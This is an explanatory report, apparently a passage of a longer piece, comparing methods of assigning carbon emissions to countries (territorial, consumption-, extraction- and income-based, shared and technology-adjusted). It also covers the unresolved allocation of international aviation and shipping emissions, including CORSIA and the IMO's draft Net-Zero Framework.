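The Global Carbon Project, an international research network, also publishes a consumption-based series that begins in 1990. It is narrower than the tracker, covering only CO2 from fossil fuels and industry. According to Our World in Data's *Per capita consumption-based CO₂ emissions* (2026), the series leaves out countries without adequate trade data, which produce about 3 percent of the global total, and doesn't assign international flights and shipping to any country. In the project's data for 2014, reproduced in Eco-Business' *Mapped*, China was already the largest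 net exporter of emissions, and Russia was second at a fifth of China's amount. The United States was the largest net importer, with net imports about twice Japan's.

Our World in Data's *How do CO2 emissions compare when we adjust for trade?* describes most of Western Europe, the Americas and many African countries as net importers of emissions, and most of Eastern Europe and Asia as net exporters. The EU includes both. Oger lists Poland, Bulgaria and Greece as net exporters, while Belgium's and Latvia's imported emissions exceed their domestic emissions. Malta's imported emissions are about five times its domestic ones. The figures for such heavy importers deserve more caution than those for China or the United States, because the choice of database can affect them most.

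About a quarter of the EU's imported emissions, or about 370 million tons, come from China. The United States and Russia follow with about 95 and 88 million tons, and more than a third come from countries outside the G20. Power generation accounts for 27 percent of imported emissions, and mining and fossil fuel extraction for another 24 percent. The power generation emissions come mostly from power stations that supply foreign factories.

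Our World in Data suggests looking at trends to judge whether a country has moved its emissions abroad, since higher consumption-based emissions alone don't show this. If territorial emissions fall while consumption-based emissions rise, the country may be offshoring them. Britain doesn't fit this pattern, because both of its totals fell between 1990 and 2022. France is a more mixed case. According to Oger, its imported emissions have risen by roughly a third since 1995 while its domestic emissions have fallen by a similar proportion, so whether its total rose or fell depends on how large each part was in 1995.

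### Who publishes these accounts, and does any target depend on them?

The UK has one of the most developed official accounts. Researchers at the University of Leeds build the model behind it, and the environment department, Defra, publishes the results as an Official Statistic. The model combines the UK's own economic data with foreign data from one of the global databases, so the choice of database can affect the official figures. *Improving the UKMRIO's Trade Data* (Kilian, Owen and Hoekstra, 2025) tested all four databases in the UK model. A companion report, *Improving the UKMRIO's Material Footprint* (Kilian, Owen and Hoekstra, 2025), notes that research on the UK's footprint has recommended switching from FIGARO to EXIOBASE.

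Eurostat compiles consumption-based figures for the EU every year. Oger wants EU climate law to require governments to track these figures as an indicator, while keeping the binding targets territorial. A policy brief published by T20 Brasil, part of a think-tank network that advises the G20, goes further and proposes that G20 countries gradually include consumption-based emissions in their targets.

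No country seems to have set a binding target for consumption-based emissions. The targets that Oger lists for the EU, the United States and China are all territorial, and so are Britain's carbon budgets. Some Swedish municipalities have consumption-based targets, which Oger recommends as examples for others.

Denmark and Sweden have adopted broader principles against moving emissions abroad, but neither principle sets a numerical target. Denmark's is in its Climate Act, and about half of the country's consumption-based emissions occur in other countries. Sweden has had a "Generational Goal" with a similar aim for two decades, and 60 percent of its footprint is overseas. These shares don't prove that either country broke its principle, since a small economy that trades a lot will have a large foreign share anyway.

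One practical problem with a binding target for consumption-based emissions is delay. The footprint that the UK government released in 2026 covers the years up to 2023, according to PACT's *Why Do Consumption-Based Emissions Matter?* (2026), a briefing that accompanied the release. A government with a yearly limit would find out about three years later whether it had stayed within it.

Another problem is that estimates change when data and methods are revised. Defra's methods report has one section on how these revisions affected the 2026 release and another on the uncertainties of extending the model back to 1990. A new database could therefore move a country above or below its limit even if its residents bought the same things. For the UK, a 10 percent revision to the 2022 consumption-based total of 740 million tons would be 74 million tons, more than two-thirds of the 107 million tons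 a year that its territorial budget allows for 2038–42.

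## Should the producer, the consumer, the extractor or all of them answer for emissions?

Better trade data would narrow the range of estimates but wouldn't settle which total a country should answer for. *Beyond Production-Based Accounting* (2025), a comparison of 23 large emitters, treats the accounts as measurements and the choice between them as a judgment about fairness. That choice can greatly change a country's rank. India ranks fourth of the 23 by territorial emissions but last by emissions per person, while Saudi Arabia moves from eleventh to first.

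The question is difficult partly because "responsible" has several meanings. *Consumption-Based Emissions Accounting and Historical Emissions* (Torpman, 2022) separates three. People are causally responsible for an outcome that would not have happened without them, morally responsible if they deserve blame for it, and remedially responsible if they have to fix it or pay for it. Treaty drafters also have to consider whom a rule can effectively bind, which may be a different party. For example, a tenant who breaks the boiler is to blame, but perhaps only the landlord can replace it.

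### Producers and consumers

The argument for holding producers responsible has three premises:

1. The producer decides how to make a product, including which fuel to burn.
2. The producer profits from making it.
3. Whoever controls a harmful activity and profits from it should answer for the harm.

A steel mill, and by extension its country, should therefore answer for the mill's emissions.

But the mill would not run without customers. In *Fairness in Emissions Accounting*, Düvel and García-Portela (2026) conclude that causation alone cannot settle who should answer for emissions, because emissions depend on both a maker and a buyer. A defender of the producer principle can reply that demand explains why the steel exists, but the mill chose a process that released two tons of CO2 instead of one. However, this reply supports only the first premise. The mill's profits may go to shareholders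 in another country, so the second premise favors counting by ownership at least as much as by territory.

The argument for holding consumers responsible is similar. Its supporters say that those who demand an activity and benefit from it should answer for its side effects, and that firms make goods because people want to buy and use them. They add that consumption-based accounting would stop rich countries from escaping responsibility by moving factories to poorer ones. Duus-Otterström and Hjorthen (2018), in *Consumption-based emissions accounting*, find no good reason to think the method is less just than the current one, and some reason to think it is more just.

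Torpman also argues from the emissions of people who are now dead. They can't pay for the damage, but people today still use what they built. Suppose the construction of an apartment house in 1850 released 2,000 tons of greenhouse gases. If the house lasts 200 years and has room for 100 people, each resident would answer for 0.1 ton a year. Existing consumption-based accounts instead count a building's emissions when it is built.

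One objection to holding consumers responsible is that they know little about how goods are made. Düvel and García-Portela hold that moral responsibility requires an opportunity to know the consequences of an action and to avoid them. Someone who buys a washing machine can rarely find out which mill made the steel. The objection is weaker against countries, because a government can commission a footprint account and require importers to disclose their suppliers. Düvel and García-Portela end with a "moderate defense" of consumption-based accounting, because they think it is more likely to identify those who are morally responsible.

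They also reject a common argument for it, that it would shift costs to rich countries. If a group of friends agree that the highest earner should pay for dinner, nobody needs to check who ordered what. A treaty that charged countries according to wealth would not need to attribute emissions to countries. This seems right in principle, but climate treaties usually express duties as emission targets, so the accounting method still affects who pays.

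### Extractors and people who earn from emissions

Extraction-based accounting counts the CO2 from a fuel against the country that took the fuel out of the ground. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI, 2013) presents it as a form of producer responsibility. Most of the carbon in extracted fuel ends up in the air, and the extracting country earned money by selling fuel it could have left in the ground. For compute, the closest counterpart to the extracting country would be the country that makes the chips.

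The choice of who answers for emissions affects a large share of the world total. In *The supply chain of CO2 emissions*, Davis, Peters and Caldeira (2011) attribute 10.2 billion tons of CO2, or 37 percent of the world total, to fuels traded between countries. They find that 6.4 billion tons, or 23 percent, came from producing traded goods. The two shares may overlap, since a country can import coal and burn it to make goods for export.

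The usual objection is that if one country stops pumping oil, another will sell more. That is partly true, but it also applies to producers and consumers. When a mill closes, a competitor may take over its orders, and when one customer buys less, a lower price may attract another. A more serious weakness is that extraction accounts give no credit for using less fuel. A country that imports all its coal could replace every coal plant with wind farms without changing its own figure. The method also leaves out emissions that don't come from fossil fuels, such as methane from cattle.

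The data on where fuels come from are fairly good. In *Global Combustion CO2 Accounting Neglects the Origin of Traded Fossil Fuels*, Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026) used energy and trade statistics to trace 39 fuels to their countries of extraction, covering 150 countries and regions in 2020. They wanted to improve territorial inventories, because coal from different places releases different amounts of CO2. Ignoring the origin of fuels made the world total 1 percent too low and changed India's figure by more than 4 percent. The same tracing could support extraction accounts, although Liu and colleagues had to fill some gaps in the trade records with averages or data from other years.

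Income-based accounting extends the idea from fuel to everything else people sell. Marques, Rodrigues and Domingos, in *Downstream emissions and the carbon trade balance between world regions*, start from the fact that every purchase involves a seller as well as a buyer. If consumers should answer for emissions because they benefit from the goods, then people who earn wages, profits or rents from supplying the inputs should answer too.

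The calculation applies the input-output method in reverse, tracing emissions back to suppliers. Suppose a power station sells $100 million of electricity and emits 1 million tons of CO2. It pays $60 million for imported gas, and the other $40 million goes to its workers, owners and government. The method assigns 60 percent of the emissions to the gas exporter and its suppliers and 40 percent to the power station's own country.

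Marques, Rodrigues and colleagues (2012), in *Income-based environmental responsibility*, applied the method to 112 regions. The data are for 2004, so they illustrate the method better than they describe the world today:

| Million tons of CO2, 2004 | Territorial | Consumption-based | Income-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 52 | 47 | 143 |
| Nigeria | 40 | 38 | 102 |
| Switzerland | 27 | 72 | 60 |
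| Russia | 1,333 | 1,017 | 1,464 |
| China | 4,071 | 3,147 | 3,451 |
| United States | 4,879 | 5,512 | 4,650 |

All three methods give the same world total, 21,731 million tons. Norway's territorial emissions look low because its electricity comes mostly from dams, but its oil and gas exports give it the highest income-based emissions per person, about 31 tons. Switzerland's income-based emissions are more than twice its territorial emissions even though it has almost no fossil fuels to sell, so income-based accounting captures more than fossil fuel extraction.

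A supplier has little say in how its customers use what they buy, but Marques and colleagues argue that it can choose its customers. Norway, for example, could lower its figure by selling fuel only to countries with efficient industries. Less efficient buyers might then get their fuel elsewhere, leaving world emissions unchanged. The figures also depend on prices. If the gas in the example rose to $80 million of the $100 million, the exporter's side would answer for 80 percent of the emissions instead of 60, even though the power station burned the same amount of gas.

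### Splitting emissions along a supply chain

Since every party contributes and benefits, it seems natural to share responsibility for the emissions among them. *A consistent input-output formulation of shared producer and consumer responsibility* (Gallego and Lenzen, 2005) presents a way to do this without double counting, but leaves open how large each share should be.

Lenzen, Murray and colleagues (2007), in *Shared producer and consumer responsibility*, proposed a rule based on value added, which is what a firm's sales bring in beyond the cost of the inputs it buys. Each firm takes its own emissions plus those its supplier passed on, keeps a share, and passes the rest to its customers. The share it keeps is

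1 − α = v / (x − T)

where α is the share it passes on, v is value added, x is total output and T is sales within the same industry. The idea is that a firm that adds a lot of value has usually changed the product a lot, so it has more control over how the product is made.

Here is an example with three firms, ignoring emissions from the mill's own inputs. Money is in thousands of dollars and emissions are in tons.

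| | Own emissions | Received from supplier | Sales | Value added | Share kept | Emissions kept | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel mill | 100 | 0 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| Parts maker | 20 | 60 | 200 | 100 | 50% | 40 | 40 |
| Carmaker | 10 | 40 | 500 | 300 | 60% | 30 | 20 |
| Final buyers | 0 | 20 | – | – | – | 20 | – |

The emissions that the parties keep add up to 130 tons, the same as the firms' own emissions. If each party is in a different country, territorial accounting assigns 100 tons to the mill's country and consumption-based accounting assigns all 130 to the buyers' country. The value-added rule gives the four countries 40, 40, 30 and 20 tons.

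An equal split at every sale would be simpler, but companies could lower their figures by adding firms to the chain. In the example, the final buyers would get 22.5 tons. If the carmaker instead sold through a dealer that added no value, the dealer would take half of that and leave the buyers with 11.25 tons. Under the value-added rule, the dealer would get nothing and the buyers would still get 20 tons.

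Lenzen and colleagues tried the idea on Australian organizations and met several objections. One was that value added also reflects scarcity. If a shortage raised the mill's sales from $100,000 to $160,000 while its input costs stayed at $60,000, its share would rise from 40 to 62.5 percent, although it had no more control over its furnace than before. Another was that a heavily polluting business with low value added keeps only a small share. Lenzen and colleagues accept this because they want responsibility to follow influence rather than damage, and they assign most of the responsibility for such a business's emissions to the industries that demand its product. That small share is hard to accept when a mine could cut its emissions cheaply but chooses not to.

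Sharing also weakens each party's incentive to cut emissions. If the mill in the example cuts 10 tons, its own figure falls by only 4, while the parts maker's falls by 3, the carmaker's by 1.8 and the buyers' by 1.2. Lenzen and colleagues see this as an advantage because it gives everyone in the chain a reason to discuss improvements with the others. But the mill pays for the new furnace, so the others need to compensate it through a higher steel price or some other payment. One of the organizations, a company that had already published its full supply-chain emissions, feared that a sudden drop due to a new method would look suspicious.

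### Giving credit to clean exporters

Under consumption-based accounting, an exporter that installs a cleaner furnace gets no credit, because its export emissions count against the foreign buyers. The method can also penalize trade that lowers world emissions. Suppose country N emits 1 ton of CO2 to make a unit of either steel or textiles, while country M emits 5 tons for steel and 2 for textiles. If N makes one more unit of steel for M and one fewer unit of textiles, while M makes one more unit of textiles for N and one fewer unit of steel, world emissions fall by 3 tons. Yet N's consumption-based figure rises by 1 ton, because a unit of its textiles now comes from M.

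Kander, Jiborn and colleagues (2015), in *National greenhouse-gas accounting for effective climate policy on international trade*, change how consumption-based accounting treats exports. Countries still add the actual emissions behind their imports, but they subtract emissions for exports at the world-market average for that industry. Kander and colleagues reason that another supplier would otherwise have provided the goods, and that the average is the best guess at how clean that supplier would have been.

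Suppose N and M each export 1 million tons of steel, and nobody else exports any. N emits 1 ton of CO2 per ton of steel and M emits 3. The average is 2, so each country subtracts 2 million tons of CO2 for its exports. Compared with ordinary consumption-based accounting, N's figure is 1 million tons lower and M's is 1 million tons higher, while the world total stays the same.

N doesn't get full credit, however, because its own steel is part of the average. If N cuts its emissions to 0.6 tons per ton of steel, world emissions fall by 0.4 million tons, but the average also falls, to 1.8 tons. N's figure drops by only 0.2 million tons, and M's rises by 0.2 million tons even though M has changed nothing. An exporter with 5 percent of the market would keep about 95 percent of the credit. Kander and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and say the method suits small changes in trade better than large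 ones.

The results cover 40 countries between 1995 and 2010. The EU's adjusted figure was lower than its territorial one, so at least part of the gap between its consumption-based and territorial emissions seems to come from cleaner technology rather than from moving factories abroad. The adjustment changed Sweden, France, Ireland and Austria from large net importers of emissions to net exporters, while the United States remained a net importer. China's adjusted figure was between its consumption-based and territorial ones, because it got credit for producing goods for others but not for the above-average emissions from producing them.

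The model had only 35 industries per country, which could distort these results. For instance, it grouped medicines with other chemicals, so a country that exports only medicines would look unusually clean even if its factories were no cleaner than those of other medicine makers.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Do national totals add up? | Can the country change the outcome? | Do its own cuts lower its figure? | Do the data exist? |
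|---|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial | Yes, except for international transport | Yes, through its own laws | Yes | Yes, in official inventories |
| Consumption-based | Yes, in a shared model | Partly, through purchases and import rules | Not when it cleans up exports | Modeled |
| Extraction-based | Yes, for fossil fuels | Yes, by extracting less | Only cuts in extraction | Mostly, in energy and trade statistics |
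| Income-based | Yes, in a shared model | Partly, through what it sells and to whom | In part | Modeled |
| Shared by value added | Yes, in a shared model | Partly, at each stage it takes part in | In part | Modeled |
| Technology-adjusted | Yes, in a shared model | Partly, through purchases and export industries | Yes, but large exporters get less credit | Modeled |

Territorial accounting does best on these tests, but they omit a requirement that Kander and colleagues consider essential. A country should not be able to lower its figure by doing something that raises world emissions. Territorial accounting fails this requirement because a country can lower its figure by closing a steel mill and importing steel from a dirtier one.

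The tests are also little help in judging fairness. In *Which emissions are mine?*, the philosopher Christian Barry argues that every accounting method proposed so far is inadequate. That seems plausible if a single number has to show both who is to blame and who should cut emissions.

### Whom can a rule bind?

A host government can regulate a steel mill directly, but an importing country can influence it only indirectly. SDG Action's *Beyond domestic emissions* lists targets for imported emissions, laws that make companies check their suppliers, environmental clauses in trade agreements, and carbon charges at the border. Most of these bind importers at home and affect the foreign mill only through its customers. Even the importers may not comply. France has a law on supplier checks, but according to SDG Action, some large French companies have filed no reports.

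This is a strong practical argument for territorial limits, but it doesn't show that consumers are blameless or that the host should pay for everything it regulates. Düvel and García-Portela give the example of fitting CO2 scrubbers to Chinese coal plants, if that is the cheapest way to cut emissions. China would regulate the plants, and other countries would pay for the scrubbers according to their wealth.

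A carbon price can be collected from one group and paid partly by another. Davis, Peters and Caldeira suggest that governments could regulate carbon at the well, mine or refinery, because relatively few companies extract and refine fuel. That could keep administrative costs down and leave fewer ways for emissions to move to unregulated places. A charge at the mine would raise the price of coal, and then of electricity and steel, so customers in other countries would pay part of the charge.

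It would still matter which government collected the money. Davis, Peters and Caldeira point out that if a consistent, unavoidable carbon price applied somewhere along the supply chain, every party would want to be the one to impose it. Governments that now attribute emissions to another country would then have a reason to claim them.

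## Why were international flights and shipping never assigned to countries?

No UN climate treaty assigns the emissions from international flights and shipping to countries. UNFCCC's *Emissions from fuels used for international aviation and maritime transport* explains that inventories list the fuel for these trips, known as bunker fuel, outside the national total, so the commitments under the climate convention and the Kyoto Protocol never covered its emissions.

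World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) puts shipping at nearly 3 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. The UN's aviation agency, ICAO, puts aviation at about 2 percent of human CO2 emissions, including domestic flights. In 1990 international aviation emitted about 435 million tons of CO2 and shipping about 441 million, by UNFCCC estimates. *Left on the High Seas* (Faber and Rensma, 2008), written for the Dutch consultancy CE Delft, reports that shipping had reached about 847 million tons by 2007, which was more than Germany's emissions.

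### Eight ways to assign a voyage

The parties to the climate convention took up the problem at their first meeting, in 1995. UNFCCC (1996) then described eight options for assigning the emissions to countries. To see how they differ, suppose a Greek company owns a ship that sails under Panama's flag, and a Danish firm operates it. The ship carries furniture from Shanghai to Rotterdam for an American retailer, which will sell it in Germany. On the way, the ship refuels in Singapore.

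| Rule | Who counts the voyage |
|---|---|
| No allocation | Nobody |
| In proportion to national emissions | Every country, with the largest shares going to the largest emitters |
| Where the fuel is sold | Singapore |
| Nationality of the carrier | Greece, Panama or Denmark, depending on whether the owner, the flag or the operator matters |
| Route of the ship | China, the Netherlands or both |
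| Route of the cargo | China, Germany or both |
| Owner of the cargo | The United States |
| National space | Each coastal state for the stretch in its waters, and nobody for the high seas |

For flights, the cargo rules also cover passengers, and the last rule refers to national airspace. About as many countries could claim a ship's emissions as could claim the compute of a rented AI chip.

The secretariat proposed eight questions for comparing the options. Could a country control the emissions it would have to count? Would the data be precise enough? Would the polluter pay, and would the result be fair? Would the method cover all international emissions and all greenhouse gases? Should it be the same for ships and aircraft, and could governments use it for projections? None of the options did well on every question.

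Leaving the emissions unallocated requires the least data and favors countries with busy ports and airports. Bunker fuel sold in the Netherlands in 1990 produced about 41 million tons of emissions, equal to nearly a quarter of its national total. No one needs to get around this rule, because it assigns nothing, but it also leaves no country responsible. ICAO and its shipping counterpart, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), can't take over that responsibility under the convention because neither is a party to it.

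Sharing the emissions in proportion to national totals is almost as simple. Every country would add about 2 percent to its total for aviation and another 2 percent for shipping, so the Netherlands would count about 7 million tons instead of 41 million. A country's share would not fall if airlines and ships bought their fuel elsewhere or ships changed flags. Countries such as France and Sweden would benefit because nuclear power and dams keep their national emissions low. Landlocked countries would have to count emissions from ships.

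The main weakness of this rule is that a country's share depends little on how much its people fly or ship. If a country with 1 percent of the world's emissions cut 1 million tons from its international flights, its share would fall by only 10,000 tons.

### Carrying cheap fuel onward

Assigning emissions to the country where the fuel is sold is easier than applying most of the other rules, because governments already collect sales figures and already treat road fuel this way. But the sales figures were incomplete. UN statistics recorded nearly 100 million tons of fuel sold to ships in 1990, leaving out countries such as China and Russia. An estimate that included all countries came to 150 million tons.

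Airlines can get around this rule by tankering, which means buying extra fuel where it is cheap and carrying it for later flights. An aircraft can load enough fuel in country A to fly to B and then to C, so A counts the emissions from both flights. The extra weight increases fuel consumption, so airlines usually avoid tankering on long flights.

Ships have more freedom to choose where they refuel. According to the UNFCCC, they refuel when it suits their schedule, fuel can make up more than half of their operating costs, and prices vary between ports. If the Netherlands taxed ship fuel, many ships could refuel in another country. Reported Dutch emissions would then fall, even though the ships burned as much fuel as before.

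Countries with expensive fuel gain from this rule, while those with cheap fuel or large hub airports lose. Developing countries have another objection. The Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse gas emissions from international aviation and allocation options* found that the rule would assign them more than a third of international aviation emissions, even though many of the passengers may live in rich countries.

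### Flags of convenience

The main argument for assigning emissions by the carrier's nationality is that a country can often influence its own airlines and shipowners wherever they operate. Airlines also tend to record the fuel they load. For ships, however, the result depends heavily on how nationality is defined. The table uses UNFCCC figures and measures fleets by carrying capacity. A dash means the country was not among the main ones listed.

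| Percent of world total | Fleet by flag, 1995 | Fleet by owner, 1992 | Fuel oil sold to ships, 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panama | 15.0 | – | – |
| Liberia | 13.5 | – | – |
| Greece | 7.2 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Japan | 3.9 | 13.3 | 7.9 |
| United States | 2.3 | 8.7 | 21.0 |
| Singapore | 2.9 | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| Netherlands | – | – | 12.3 |

Panama and Liberia have large fleets because they offer flags of convenience, which let foreign owners register ships in a country with which they have little other connection. By 2007, the ten largest registries held more than two-thirds of the world's registered tonnage, and Greece was the only one of the ten with a Kyoto target. Yet owners from industrialized countries controlled more than two-thirds of the fleet for which Faber and Rensma had ownership figures.

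The flag state would have some of the necessary data, because MARPOL, the treaty on pollution from ships, requires ships to log their fuel deliveries. But the flag state often has little to do with how its ships operate, and owners can easily change flags. If only Greek-flagged ships had to cut emissions, a Greek owner could register a ship in Panama and keep sailing the same route with the same fuel.

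Assigning emissions to the owner's country would avoid this problem, but governments would have to collect new data on fuel use. Many Greek- and Norwegian-owned ships rarely visit their owners' countries. The secretariat still thought the owner's country had the best chance of influencing a ship's emissions. It considered the operator's country a less promising choice, partly because the data would be harder to collect.

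Airlines can also change their nationality by moving their base, merging or leasing aircraft from abroad. Countries with large international airlines would have to count many flights that never touch their territory. Developing countries as a group would gain, since airlines from rich countries buy much of the aviation fuel sold in developing countries.

### Routes, passengers and cargo

Assigning emissions by route makes tankering and changes of flag pointless, because a voyage from Shanghai to Rotterdam has the same endpoints whatever flag the ship flies and wherever it refuels. But governments would have to share information and estimate the fuel used on each trip, which is hard for ships that make many short stops. No agreed method existed in 1996. The Danish agency later thought air traffic control records could provide the data for flights.

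Operators could still get around a rule that assigns emissions by route by adding stops or transferring goods between ships at sea. For example, if the Netherlands counted only the last leg of each incoming voyage, a ship from Shanghai could stop in Morocco first, and the Dutch total would include only the shorter trip from Morocco. Countries with large hub airports would also be at a disadvantage, because they would have to count flights carrying many passengers who are only changing planes.

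Following the passengers and cargo instead of the aircraft could solve the hub problem in principle, although the Danish agency still expected hubs to do badly. This method also requires dividing fuel between passengers and freight, because passenger aircraft often carry both. For example, an aircraft might burn 60 tons of fuel while carrying 15 tons of freight and 300 passengers, who weigh 30 tons with their luggage. If the fuel is divided by weight, the freight is assigned 20 tons. If the passengers' share also includes 15 tons of seats and cabin equipment, the freight is assigned only 15 tons.

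A rule based on where passengers come from or who owns the cargo would be the closest to consumption-based accounting. The Danish agency thought it fitted the polluter-pays principle better than the other options. The rule would favor hubs and developing countries. But airlines may not be free to share data on passengers' origins, and cargo can change owners during a voyage. A cargo owner could probably also avoid the rule by putting the goods in a foreign subsidiary's name. The data were so poor that a Dutch study of this option used each country's economic output instead.

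The last option, counting emissions in national airspace and waters, is the same territorial rule that applies to factories. It would require data on how much fuel each craft burns along its route, and it would favor countries far from the main shipping lanes and flight paths. Its main flaw is that no country would count emissions on or over the high seas. A coastal state would also have little power over the ships whose emissions it had to count, because ships that meet global standards have a legal right to pass through its waters.

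### Five options and no agreement

In December 1996 the convention's scientific advisory body narrowed the list to five options (UNFCCC 1996). Emissions could be left unallocated, or assigned by fuel sales, the nationality of the carrier, the route of the craft, or the route of the passengers or cargo. Data problems can't fully explain this choice, because the advisory body kept both route options, which the secretariat had marked as less practical, and dropped the option of sharing emissions in proportion to national totals, to which the secretariat had raised no such objection.

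The EU wanted the parties to settle on one option by 2005, but its own members hadn't agreed on one. In December 2002 Denmark, which then held the EU presidency, asked member states and the European Commission for their preferences. Six member states had replied by the time the Danish agency finished its report, and only Austria and Spain ranked the options. In the table, 1 is the first choice.

| | Fuel sales | Nationality of carrier | Route of craft | Route of passengers or cargo | Other |
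|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, for aviation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | – |
| Commission, for shipping | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | – |
| Austria | 2 | – | 3 | – | 1 |
| Spain, for aviation | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | – |

The three replies were preliminary and too few to show what the EU as a whole wanted, but each gave a different first choice for aviation. Austria's first choice was to assign emissions to airlines and shipping companies, each with its own cap, rather than to countries.

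The main obstacle to assigning these emissions to countries was probably political. The Danish agency found that most countries' aviation emissions were much the same whether it used fuel sales, the route of the aircraft, or that of the passengers and cargo. According to Faber and Rensma, a workshop in Oslo also concluded that several options were technically feasible.

The parties missed the EU's deadline. According to UNFCCC's *Chronological development under the SBSTA*, they couldn't agree on any conclusions about bunker fuels at three consecutive sessions of the advisory body, from December 2018 to December 2019. In November 2025 they postponed the subject until June 2026.

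### Kyoto Article 2.2

One reason for the lack of progress is that, under Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol, industrialized countries were to pursue limits or reductions in bunker emissions through two other bodies, ICAO and the IMO. The article set no amount or deadline and didn't assign the emissions to anyone. In a separate decision at Kyoto, countries asked the advisory body to keep working on how to include these emissions in national inventories.

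This arrangement brought together two principles that are hard to reconcile. Under the climate convention's principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", all countries share the problem but rich ones should do more, so only industrialized countries had Kyoto targets. IMO rules, by contrast, apply equally to ships of every flag. Many developing countries argued in both agencies that measures covering their ships and aircraft would conflict with the climate treaties. But exempting their ships would have encouraged owners to switch to those countries' flags.

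Faber and Rensma also blame the split in negotiations. Climate negotiators discussed who should be responsible for the emissions, while ICAO and the IMO discussed how to reduce them. A government that accepted its share would therefore have taken on an obligation without knowing what policies it could use or what they would cost.

They saw two ways to reconcile the principles:

- Duties could vary by route. Ships on routes to industrialized countries would face limits, and all ships on a given route would follow the same rules.
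- All ships could pay the same charge, with much of the money going to developing countries.

Faber and Rensma's figures give some support to the first approach. Differences in countries' economic output explained 15 percent of the variation in the size of their registered fleets, 30 percent for the fleets they owned and 75 percent for the value of their trade. Assigning emissions by route therefore seems more likely to place the burden on rich countries than assigning them by flag. This evidence is indirect because Faber and Rensma lacked data on routes and used trade as a substitute.

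### Aviation: offsets by route

ICAO took an approach similar to the first. In October 2016 its member states agreed to set up CORSIA, the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation. Airlines must buy offsets for some of their emissions above a baseline. An offset is a credit for one ton of CO2 that a project elsewhere has kept out of the air or removed from it.

The original baseline was the average of 2019 and 2020 emissions, according to *Fact sheet CORSIA* from IATA, the airlines' trade association. The pandemic would have made that figure unusually low, so ICAO changed it. Since 2024 the baseline has been 85 percent of 2019 emissions.

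How much each airline has to offset depends on the growth of the whole sector. Suppose flights on the covered routes emitted 400 million tons in both 2019 and 2024. The baseline is 340 million tons, so the sector exceeds it by 60 million tons, or 15 percent of its 2024 emissions. Governments apply this percentage, known as the growth factor, to each airline's emissions, as GreenAir News explains. An airline that emitted 2 million tons on covered routes would have to buy offsets for 300,000 tons. The same 15 percent would apply whether the airline had grown or shrunk since 2019.

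CORSIA, ICAO's offsetting scheme for international flights, covers a route only if the states at both ends take part. ICAO's *CORSIA FAQs* (2024) lists this route-based approach among the scheme's key design elements. An airline must buy offsets for a covered route even if its home state has not joined, so changing its home state would not exempt it. But if a state stays out, no airline needs offsets for flights to or from that state.

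When CORSIA's current phase began in 2024, 126 states took part, and by January 2026 the number had risen to 130. According to Aviation Benefits Beyond Borders' industry fact sheet *Understanding CORSIA* (2020), participation becomes mandatory in 2027 except for small island states, the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and states with less than 0.5 percent of air traffic. The scheme can therefore place lighter obligations on poorer countries while applying the same rules to competing airlines on the same route.

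CORSIA has had limited effect so far. According to the certification company Normec, the growth factor was zero from 2021 to 2023, so airlines had nothing to offset. The 2020 fact sheet estimated that offsets would total about 1 billion tons through 2035, while Aviation Benefits Beyond Borders' *CORSIA explained* puts the total at around 2.5 billion. Emissions from flights can keep rising even when airlines buy offsets.

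Offsets also bring back the question of national accounts, because each offset project is in some country. If that country counts the emission cut toward its own target, two parties have claimed the same cut. A British royal commission warned in 2002 that emissions trading between aviation and other sectors would lead to such double counting unless national inventories included international flights.

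### Shipping: a charge on every fleet

The IMO chose something closer to the second approach, with one set of rules for all ships and a fund for developing countries. In April 2025 its members approved a draft Net-Zero Framework, which would have limited greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel and tightened the limits between 2028 and 2035.

The draft set two limits for each year on a ship's emissions per unit of energy. Suppose the stricter limit is 80 grams of CO2-equivalent and the looser is 90. A ship at 95 grams would pay a lower price for the 10 grams between the limits and a higher price for the 5 grams above both. It would pay by buying "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund to help developing countries make their shipping cleaner, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026).

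After approving the framework, the members still had to adopt it. Before the adoption meeting in October 2025, the United States threatened sanctions and visa restrictions against countries that backed a global fee. The members then accepted a Saudi motion to postpone the decision for a year, according to ABC News' *Countries again delay decision on global fee for shipping emissions* (2026).

The talks in late 2026 did not resolve the dispute. Most states that spoke at a working group in November still supported the framework's basic design, according to University College London researchers cited in Ship & Bunker's *IMO Working Group Ends With No Agreed Text* (2026). But Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) reported that some delegations argued that MARPOL's air pollution rules, which the framework would amend, don't allow mandatory payments.

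On December 4, 2026, the IMO ended its meeting without voting on adoption. Members agreed instead on an outline for a new legal text, which they will negotiate in April 2027. Under the outline, the rules would take effect in 2029 and the first compliance period would begin in January 2030, according to Gao's (2026) report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*.

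The outline starts with a single limit that would later split into two, but it doesn't specify when the split would happen or how strict the limits would be. It would also let companies invest in projects that make shipping cleaner instead of paying into the fund. Carbon Brief quotes a delegate who expects most of this money to go to profitable projects, with small island states benefiting last. That would undermine the compromise between the two principles, because the fund was the framework's main way to treat all ships equally while giving poorer countries extra help.

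### Rules for operators instead of countries

CORSIA and the draft shipping framework both require operators to pay. Governments collect data and enforce the rules, but the emissions don't count toward any country's total. This is close to Austria's first choice in 2002, although neither scheme gives each company a fixed cap.

Global rules let governments regulate emissions from international flights and shipping without agreeing on which country they belong to. They also make flags of convenience much less useful, as long as the state where a ship re-registers enforces them. That condition is important, but in 1996 the states that had accepted the main IMO treaties already accounted for around 98 percent of the world's tonnage.

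The disadvantage is that no country has to make up the shortfall if international shipping misses its targets. The IMO's climate strategy calls for the sector's emissions to fall at least 20 percent below their 2008 level by 2030 and at least 70 percent by 2040, but no state is assigned a share of these cuts. According to Gao, shipping's carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of transport, was 33 percent lower in 2025 than in 2008, but total emissions can still rise if trade grows faster than efficiency improves.

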